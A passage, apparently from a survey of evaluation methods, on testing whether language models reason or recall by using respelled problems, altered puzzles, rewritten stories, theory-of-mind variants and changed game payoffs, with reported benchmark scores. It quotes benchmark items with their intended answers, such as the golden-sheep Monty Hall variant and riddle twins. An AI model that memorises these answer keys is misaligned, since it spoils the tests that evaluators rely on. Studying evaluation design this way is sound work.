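Neither change improved the scores on the respelled problems, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the gap. But the gap shrank from 0.037 to 0.006 with dashes and to 0.018 with single letters. The familiar tokens may have been helping with the original words, or breaking up those words may also have made it harder for the model to use its knowledge of the language. The scores are too low to distinguish between these explanations. The larger falls in well-documented languages are ambiguous for the same reason, since tokenizers handle those languages best in their normal spelling.

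A trial with people gives a rough idea of how much harder the respelled problems are to read. Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 people who spoke only English one of six easy problems, in either its original spelling or a new one. Respelling lowered scores by 5.8 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The participants didn't know the languages in the problems, so the drop probably came from the odd spellings.

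On the same six problems, models with extended reasoning also lost 5.8 points. Reading difficulty could explain their entire drop. That doesn't apply to Japanese or Finnish, because the researchers chose languages that online translation couldn't help with. Most participants also scored close to zero, which left little room for a bigger drop.

As with renamed stories, a cleaner control would be to disguise puzzles that no model has seen. Beyer and Reed had 4,250 suitable puzzles but didn't disguise them, because they expected no effect from training data. Corrêa and colleagues came closer by using new tasks, which had no answers to remember. GPT-5 still solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names became random strings, so a drop of that size can happen without any memory of the answers.

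## Changing a puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong

Strong models often recognize a famous puzzle even when it has been disguised. Changing a fact that the answer depends on avoids this problem, because the remembered answer is then wrong even if the model recognizes the puzzle.

### Building a variant

The first step is to look at the known solution, because it shows which facts matter. In one old riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch only three fish, yet one of the fathers says they can have one each. They can, because there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. The riddle works only if there are fewer fish than the four people the wording suggests, so Fascendini and colleagues changed three fish to four to make a matching version without the trick.

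Next, the evaluator has to solve the new version from scratch and check that the old answer is now wrong. Here, two fathers and two sons are meant to be four people with a fish each, but the old answer still works because a grandfather, father and son who catch four fish can have one each, with one left over. The answer key accepts only four people, so a model could lose the point for an answer that fits the text. Adding that no fish were left over would have ruled out the old answer.

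Whoever writes a variant knows what it is supposed to mean and so can easily miss loopholes like this. Someone who has never seen the original can help by solving the variant and looking for other answers that fit. If there are few enough possibilities, a short program can check them all. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a variant whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer, which is useful but finds only the loopholes that models happen to use.

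### The golden sheep

In the classic Monty Hall problem, the player wants the car and should switch doors. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changes what the player wants. Three doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the player wants this "golden sheep" instead of the car. The player can tell the two sheep apart, but the host can't. The player picks a door, and the host opens one of the other doors, choosing at random among those that hide a sheep. This reveals the ordinary sheep. Should the player switch?

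Imagine 600 games. The first door hides each of the three prizes in about 200 of them.

| Behind the first door | Games | What the host can show | Games in which he shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | Only the ordinary sheep | 200 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | Only the golden sheep | 0 |
| Car | 200 | Either sheep, at random | 100 |

The player has seen the ordinary sheep, so only 300 of the 600 games are still possible. The golden sheep is behind the first door in 200 of them and behind the other closed door in 100. Keeping the first door therefore wins with probability

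$$\frac{\frac13\cdot 1}{\frac13\cdot 1+\frac13\cdot 0+\frac13\cdot\frac12}=\frac23.$$

A model that remembers the classic solution can also use it to get this version right if it notices which prize the player wants. The car is still behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, so a player who wants the golden sheep should stay rather than switch.

The answer depends on the host being unable to tell the sheep apart. Suppose he could, and avoided showing the golden one whenever possible. Then he would show the ordinary sheep in all 200 games in which the car is behind the first door, and keeping and switching would be equally good. If the puzzle didn't say that the host can't tell the sheep apart, a model could reasonably have answered that switching makes no difference.

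Avena and colleagues put the question to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without extended reasoning. Several models advised switching, so the error persisted in 2026. They don't report which models made it or how often, so its frequency is unknown.

The golden sheep was one of 20 counterintuitive probability problems. The models averaged 0.59 out of 1 on these problems and 0.96 on 50 exercises from a university textbook. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. The gap between the two averages doesn't measure recall, because the sets contain different problems and the counterintuitive ones may be harder.

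### Twenty-five puzzles and 149 variants

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested altered puzzles on a larger scale in October 2025. They gathered 25 puzzles from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections, along with some that ChatGPT wrote and people edited. They made 149 variants by hand, changing numbers or constraints so that the answer was different.

In one variant, a man can escape by measuring out four liters of water with some jugs, but one of the jugs already holds exactly four liters, so he doesn't need to pour anything. In another, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules this out, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald.

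The table shows the share of the 149 variants that each model solved. For the five open models, it also gives the score with a stricter prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 59.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
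| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but don't give the scores. If it was close to 100%, even o3's accuracy fell by about 40 points on the variants. Some of that drop may come from faults in the variants, since a few of the intended answers are debatable. The researchers also report, without figures, that people did better than the models on the variants.

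One altered riddle concerns a condemned man who must choose between three rooms. In the usual version, the lions in the third room haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days, and the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires". The intended answer is the first room, apparently because the fire is in a fireplace, which is easy to miss. But GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions, explaining that lions would be dead or harmless after three days without food. That is false, and it's what a model would write if it were recalling the three-year version. The explanations are therefore better evidence of recall here than the score.

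Models that reason at length did better. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The other two pairs showed smaller advantages. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33 variants that 2.5 Flash missed and missed 18 that Flash solved, while the corresponding counts for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 Sonnet were 37 and 25. The researchers present these as comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways, so extended reasoning may account for only part of the difference.

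### What kinds of errors the models made

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify every step in 50 solutions by the open models. Depending on the model, 46–51% of steps went from a correct premise to a correct conclusion, and 17–19% only restated a clue. Another 25–35% went from a correct or incorrect premise to a wrong conclusion, and fewer than 6% went from a wrong premise to a correct conclusion.

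They sorted the faulty premises into five types:

- too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27%)
- an assumption that the puzzle doesn't support (21–23%)
- a misstatement of the puzzle's facts (18–22%)
- an error carried over from an earlier step (17–20%)
- a false inference from earlier information (13–15%)

Among the faulty conclusions, 33–38% came from failing to eliminate wrong options. Others came from a wrong premise or an error in logic. GPT-4o's classifications agreed with those of human annotators only 71% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points between error types mean little.

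The paper concludes that phantom recall and overlong reasoning dominate the errors, but none of its error categories counts phantom recall separately. A model that remembers three years when the text has three days would be counted as misstating the puzzle's facts, and so would a model that misread the number. A more direct measure of phantom recall would be the share of wrong answers that match the original puzzle's answer.

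The stricter prompt told the models to read the problem twice, show every step and check the answer against the question. It also banned memorized solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations that the text didn't give. The open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points, and the paper reports a gain of about 10% for the closed ones. The improvement is useful, but the best open model still missed more than two in five variants. The researchers developed the prompt by correcting failures on benchmark problems. If those problems included the puzzles tested here, the gain on new puzzles could be smaller.

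### Riddles with the trick removed

The twins that Fascendini and colleagues wrote are easier to judge than many logic puzzles because most can be solved just by taking the words literally. In one original, you are trapped in a room with three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. In the twin, the first door leads to an empty room, so choosing correctly doesn't require knowing how long a lion can live without food.

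Each model answered every item ten times in separate sessions. The prompt called the items "word problems" and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses and agreed closely with a human grader on a sample of 240. The last column of the table estimates how often a model looked for a trick in a typical twin, which had none.

| Model | Riddles correct | Twins correct | Looked for a trick in a twin |
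|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that did worst on the original riddles did best on the twins. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 20 points on the twins, but an evaluator who used only the original riddles would rank Opus higher.

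In 90.8% of the wrong answers to the twins question, the model was looking for a trick. Some of these answers recalled the original riddle's trick, and others invented a new one because the question sounded like a riddle. Both kinds fail to use the text as written, but only the first involves recall of a particular source.

Some twins still allow the old answer. In one original, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he saves himself by saying "I'll be hanged". In the twin, he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement will save him. The old reply still creates a paradox, because if they hang him, he told the truth and should have gone free, and if they free him, he lied. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but after finding cases like this they accepted valid alternatives in their main results and also reported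 the original scoring. The models did much worse on the twins than on the originals under both scoring methods.

### How people handled the same riddles

Each person in the study answered three riddles and three twins, on paper and without a time limit. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of the riddles and only 11.6% of the twins, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models. People's typical mistake was also the opposite of the models'. Taking the question literally accounted for 57.6% of people's errors on the riddles.

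The choice of scoring matters more for people than the main result suggests. They got 50.5% of the riddles right with the alternatives accepted, but only 36.7% when only the standard answer counted. Their score on the twins hardly changed, falling from 80.5% to 77.4%. Many of them had evidently found sensible solutions other than the famous ones, as one would expect from people who didn't know the riddles. The researchers removed only eight of the 600 answers because the participant already knew the riddle.

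The people and the models took slightly different tests. Each person saw a mixed set of six riddles and twins, and could have learned from an obviously literal question that some items had no trick. The models saw each item on its own, and none used extended reasoning. The comparison would be fairer if a model got the same mixed set with extended reasoning switched on.

### Keeping or breaking the solution method

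A model can also remember how to solve a type of problem without remembering the answer to a particular problem. To distinguish these two kinds of recall, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American high-school competition problems, and wrote two variants of each, both with new answers. One variant could be solved by the original method, usually with different numbers, while the other needed a new method.

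In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three of them, chosen at random, are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways for them to be consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the method-breaking variant, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The order matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the neighbors can go in either order, which gives 20 successful arrangements and an answer of 1/36.

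Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that the three people must sit together, but then went back to the original problem and answered 1/12. When asked the same question 20 times, it was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from going back to the original problem.

Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, and a second person checked each answer. The researchers then re-examined every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. They tested 18 models without access to tools, because a short program could solve many of the problems by brute force. These are some of the results from February 2025:

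| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% |
| o1-preview | 87.81% | 87.81% | 72.40% |
| GPT-4o | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% |

The best-known figure from the paper is o1-mini's fall of 16.49 points, which is the difference between its scores on the two kinds of variant. Measured from the original problems, the fall is 15.78 points. The model handled new numbers well, so it hadn't merely memorized the original answers.

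GPT-4o's smaller drop on the same-method variants looks more like a result of recalling particular problems. MATH has a training portion, which developers are free to train on, and a test portion. GPT-4o lost 7.9 points on variants of training problems but only 0.9 on variants of test problems.

The drop on the new-method variants is harder to interpret because the variants are also harder problems. The students had instructions to write variants that needed deeper understanding and more difficult techniques. A person who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on the variants too. The altered chameleon puzzle that Malek and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is easier than the original.

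Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved at least one of the easier versions, and attributed 40% to memorization. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was 25%. The o1-mini sample is small, but it suggests that memorization caused less than half of these errors. For most models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers to the new-method variants matched the original problem's answer. When a model did give the old answer, it had usually ignored or misunderstood the changed condition, and had almost never copied its working from the original.

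In another case, the original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the variant asked for only the smallest. o1-mini answered the variant correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both, which answered the original question.

The researchers also gave the models the original problem and its solution before asking the variant. This test comes closer to showing cause and effect because it controls whether the model has the old solution available. Seeing the old solution helped nearly every model on the same-method variants. On the new-method variants, it fixed many errors but also led the same models to miss other problems they had previously solved, so the net gain for most models was under five points.

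### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

People make mistakes when they type out a famous puzzle. Someone who asks how two fathers and two sons can share four fish may well have meant three. A helpful assistant often corrects small slips without comment, so a model that answers the original puzzle may have detected the change and treated it as a typo.

The objection is strongest when the altered text is odd. In a classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which has a probability of 1/4, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the version from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is 0, because they all go the same way. Three models answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly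 pick a direction".

That seems a fair response to a sentence that doesn't quite make sense, especially with the assumption stated. An unexplained answer of 3/4 would be worse, because the user couldn't tell that the model had changed the question. The evaluator could have avoided the problem by writing that all three ants walk clockwise.

Mistaking the change for a misprint can't explain every failure. Nobody would add a billionaire and a lost sheep to the Monty Hall problem by accident, so that explanation doesn't work for a model that advises switching there. The seating problem also spells out its new condition at length. The riddle twins are less clear-cut. They are grammatical and make sense, but it's strange to ask how something is possible when it obviously is, and a reader might suspect that the trick had been left out by mistake.

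Evaluators can test whether a model is taking the change for a mistake by telling it that the text is intentional. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) does this with elementary-school problems that have slightly altered conditions. Its warning, in Chinese, says that the problem contains no mistakes and should be answered exactly as written. The 23 models in the study often lost more than half their score on the altered problems in a comparison that included the warning. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, among the best reasoning models of early 2025, often lost more than 60%.

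The stricter prompt for the 149 puzzle variants banned standard interpretations that the text didn't state, so its effect roughly indicates how much such a warning can help. The five open models improved by at most 10.1 points, and the prompt's other instructions probably account for some of that gain. If the models followed the ban, misprints explain only a small part of their errors.

Evaluators should report scores both with and without a warning, because the two scores measure different abilities. Without a warning, the model has to notice the change and decide what the user meant, whereas with one it only has to follow the text. Evaluators should also try the warning on the original puzzles. If it lowers scores there, it may be making the model look for changes that aren't there.

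### Getting every version right

A single attempt at a single variant can easily mislead, as o1-mini's 15 right answers out of 20 show. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, with much newer models. The test, from November 2026, has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

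The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single try. With four tries, they could solve every group. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a group, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group with several tries and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

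Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random mistakes, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. It would look unreliable even if the changes between versions made no difference. To find out whether the changes matter, an evaluator can compare repeated tries at the same version with tries at different versions. If a model always solves one version and always fails another, the change in the question is causing the failures.

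These results provide little evidence about recall, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of adapting famous ones. They also kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in four tries, so the questions aren't typical of easy tasks. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions about images, which the models may have misread. Extra reasoning helped much less with image questions than with text questions.

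The same approach would improve tests that use altered famous puzzles. An evaluator could write four versions of the golden sheep problem, two in which the player should stay and two in which the player should switch, and give each to the model several times. A model that always advises staying would get half of the answers right, as would one that always recites the classic solution of switching. Only a model that works out what the player wants would get all four versions right every time.

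## Altering the events or rules of familiar stories, dilemmas and games

A *counterfactual rewrite* is a version of a known story, event or game with changed events or rules. Changing one number in a short puzzle can be enough to make the remembered answer wrong. Stories take more work to rewrite because their later events depend on the earlier ones.

### Rewriting a story

In O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi" (1905), a poor couple exchange Christmas presents. Della has sold her long hair to buy a chain for Jim's gold watch, and Jim has sold the watch to buy combs for her hair. An evaluator could change one event so that Jim borrows the money for the combs from his employer and keeps the watch.

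The evaluator has to carry that change through the rest of the story. In the original, Della asks for the watch to see how the chain looks on it, and Jim admits that he has sold it. In the altered version, he takes out the watch and attaches the chain. He no longer has a reason to suggest putting both presents away for later, and the narrator can't say that both of them sacrificed their greatest treasures. A final reading should catch anything left over from the old version. If one mention of the sale remains, the story contradicts itself, and the text may support a model's old answer.

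| Question | Original answer | Answer after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| How did Jim pay for the combs? | He sold his watch | He borrowed the money |
| Which present can its new owner use that evening? | Neither | The chain |
| Why can't Della wear the combs? | She has cut off her hair | She has cut off her hair |

If a model answers that Jim sold his watch, it hasn't accepted the new premise, so its answer about which present is usable doesn't test its reasoning. If it answers that he borrowed the money but still says that neither present is any use, it has accepted the premise but failed to reason from it. The question about Della's hair is a control because the change doesn't affect it. A model that gets this question wrong may be having trouble with the whole story, or may have inferred that the rewrite changed more than it did.

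It's best to ask these questions in separate sessions, because asking how Jim paid reminds the model of the change. The drawback is that a model can state a fact when asked directly and still overlook it while answering something else. Asking for a one-sentence explanation helps. If the model writes that the chain is useless because Jim has no watch, it has reverted to the original story.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

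Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this approach with rules instead of events. They treated each task as a function $f_w$, whose correct answer $f_w(x)$ depends on the input $x$ and on the rules of the "world" $w$. An ordinary test uses new inputs under the usual rules. They changed the rules, and added a simple question to check whether the model had understood them. These are five of their 11 tasks:

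| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Which number comes next? |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Where do these pieces start? |
| Working out what Python code does | A list starts at item 0 | A list starts at item 1 | Look up an item in a list |
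| Completing a set of three cards in the game SET | Number of symbols all the same or all different | Two the same, one different | Is this set valid? |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict common sense | Which premise is true? |

In base 9, for example, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that ignored the instruction would answer 81. To check that a model understands base 9, an evaluator could ask it what number comes after 38 (the answer is 40). In the altered chess game, a knight can't go to f3 on the first move, although that is one of the most common opening moves in ordinary chess.

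Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, all from early 2023. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed checks of whether it understood the new rules, so misunderstanding them can't explain most of its losses. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked addition examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

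The drawing task shows why passing a check isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues asked for code that would draw an object upside down and add a straight line at what would normally be the top. In some of its drawings, GPT-4 applied the instruction only to the easy part, putting the line in the right place for an upside-down picture but leaving the house or penguin upright.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models remembered particular answers. They might have done so for the addition problems, since there are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. But they also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. That may reflect familiarity with the method rather than recall of particular sums.

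Some of the changed tasks may also have been harder. In one, the model had to give a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. A musician might find the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues, who didn't test people, acknowledge this problem. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, so ordinary scores still carried information about ability.

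### When the text contradicts what the model knows

A counterfactual rewrite can require a model to reason from a premise that contradicts what it learned in training. If the premises are that all fish live in trees and that trout are fish, it follows that trout live in trees. A model that rejects this conclusion as absurd has judged whether it is true in the real world instead of whether it follows from the premises.

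Wu and colleagues found signs of this error in a set of logic problems. They asked the models whether each premise and conclusion was true in the real world, then compared the answers with the models' accuracy on the problems. All four models did better when more of the premises were true. They also did better when the conclusion's real-world truth matched the correct answer, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion and ignored the premises. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

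*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) reports that earlier studies found models can follow hypothetical premises but do worse when these conflict with well-established facts. It also cites evidence that larger models can fail even more badly than smaller ones when a test redefines something familiar. This may be because larger models have learned the familiar meaning more thoroughly.

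One control is to put the same argument in invented words. If a model accepts that all velks live in trees and that dorbs are velks, it should conclude that dorbs live in trees. A model that gets this right but fails the same argument about trout can do the logic, and the conflict with its knowledge causes the failure. If it fails both, the cause is either its reasoning or how the question is asked. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, breaking counterfactual reasoning into steps to find which ones cause difficulty.

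When a test alters historical events, the evaluator should say that the account is fictional and ask what happened according to the account. Suppose a passage says that the Prussians never reached Waterloo and that Napoleon won. If the question is just "Who won the Battle of Waterloo?", a model that answers "Wellington and Blücher" would be marked wrong, even though it is right about the real battle and users generally want models to correct false statements.

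### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, she will look for the marble in the basket because she doesn't know Anne moved it. Researchers have published and discussed so many versions since the 1980s that a language model could easily have learned the pattern that people look where the object used to be.

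In the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave stories of this kind to language models and concluded that the best one, a November 2022 version of GPT-3.5, performed about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023) altered two of the stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In the original version of one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" as what Sam believes is inside. In the original version of the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "basket" as where John believes the cat is.

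Ullman's changes should have ruled out those answers. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 still gave them when completing a sentence about what the character believed or thought:

| Change to the story | Old answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
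| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are see-through | First container | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

The question about Mark is probably the most damaging, because it barely alters the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence as if he did have one.

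Some of the other rewrites have flaws. The version with the phone call keeps the original's sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which fits badly with the news that Mark is going to move the cat and points toward the old answer. In the version where Sam can't read, she has no reason to believe that the bag holds either chocolate or popcorn.

The results also depended on how Ullman asked. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate. But when the sentence to complete was about what she was delighted to find and loved eating, the model gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. Ullman had first reported an error on this prompt too, then traced it to an accidental double space in the text.

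Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked two of 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that the model failed. Ullman had already argued against judging the model by counting its successes. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because the failure suggests that it had memorized the easy products.

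Ullman is right about what a well-made variant can reveal, but eight variants of two stories can't show how common the problem is. Kosinski's revised test largely addresses both concerns. Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model gets credit for a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly, so always giving the false-belief answer fails every task. The GPT-3.5 model that had seemed comparable to a nine-year-old solved only 20% of the tasks. According to the published version (2024), GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children.

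A model can fail a true-belief story for reasons other than an inability to reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. An evaluator could check for this by asking what the character can see. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly includes a true-belief task as a baseline to distinguish poor comprehension from a lack of theory of mind.

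A simple true-belief story can also reveal that a model has learned the usual plot. In an example from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. When Natalie left the room before the move, ChatGPT correctly said she would look in box A. When the story left out her departure, ChatGPT still said her first instinct would be to look there.

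Matched controls do not rule out every alternative explanation. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that Kosinski should also test for associative learning, as researchers do with animals. A model might have learned to associate words such as "left the room" with one answer and "saw" with another. New stories that describe the same situation in unusual ways would make such associations less useful.

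All these scores are for models from 2022 and 2023. As Ullman warned, the stories may since have become familiar to models, like the altered river crossing, so a fair retest would need new stories with the same kinds of changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about GPT-4's good results on older theory-of-mind tests, which were probably in its training data.

### Medical and moral dilemmas

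Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, altered lateral-thinking puzzles and medical-ethics cases and gave each question to seven models ten times. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2025), they report that the models often gave the expected answer instead of adapting to the details of the case. They present the cases as illustrations, so the results show that the error occurs, but not how often a hospital should expect it.

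In a standard ethics case, parents refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. An evaluator could rewrite the case so that the parents agree to the transfusion. If a model still recommends going to court to override a refusal, its values may be good, but it has the facts wrong. Its defense of the child's interests, however careful, doesn't apply to this family. In a hospital, that answer could delay treatment and damage the parents' trust.

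Moral dilemmas are harder to score than puzzles because people disagree about the answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many philosophers would pull the lever, but some wouldn't. An evaluator who wants an answer key should therefore change the facts enough to remove the disagreement. If the main track is empty and five people are on the side track, pulling the lever is wrong under practically every moral theory.

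A model that pulls the lever "to save the five" has recalled the usual answer. A model that describes a painful conflict between saving lives and not causing harm is also wrong, because it has recalled the usual debate and this version contains no such conflict. To test comprehension of the new facts, the evaluator can ask who will die if nobody touches the lever. If the model correctly answers that nobody will, but still recommends pulling it, it has failed to use that fact in its recommendation.

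An altered dilemma with an obvious answer can show that a model is relying on recall, but passing it takes very little moral reasoning. To study how a model handles real disagreement, the evaluator has to keep the conflict and vary one consideration at a time. The number of people at risk might matter, and so might whether they agreed to the danger, but the color of the trolley shouldn't. New settings are better for this than the trolley problem, where the model could be repeating what people have written about each variation. A model's verdict on the original trolley problem is weak evidence of how it would advise a doctor in a situation nobody has written about.

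### New payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Games with numerical payoffs have the advantage that an evaluator can calculate how a change affects each move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Georgousis and colleagues turned it into another famous game, the Stag Hunt, by swapping two payoffs:

| Your move | Other player's move | Your points in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Your points in the Stag Hunt |
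|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but in the Stag Hunt, a player does better by matching the other's choice. If the other player in the Stag Hunt cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $1+5q$ on average and defecting earns $2+2q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 1/3.

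Georgousis and colleagues changed the names of the moves (to "stag" and "hare"), the payoffs, or both. Each game lasted 16 rounds, and the models saw the results of earlier rounds. The table shows each model's average points over five games against a copy of itself, using a plain prompt. Full cooperation earns 64 points with the original payoffs and 96 with the new ones.

| Model | Original | New names | New payoffs | Both |
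|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |

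The paper appears to have swapped the scores for new names with the scores for both changes, so those columns follow the payoffs instead of the paper's labels. It lists 96 points for full cooperation when only the names changed, which the original payoffs don't allow.

The best models had already cooperated in every round of the original game, so they could have ignored the new payoffs completely and still gone from 64 to 96. Their scores of 96 therefore don't establish that they responded to the new incentives, although Georgousis and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence that they did.

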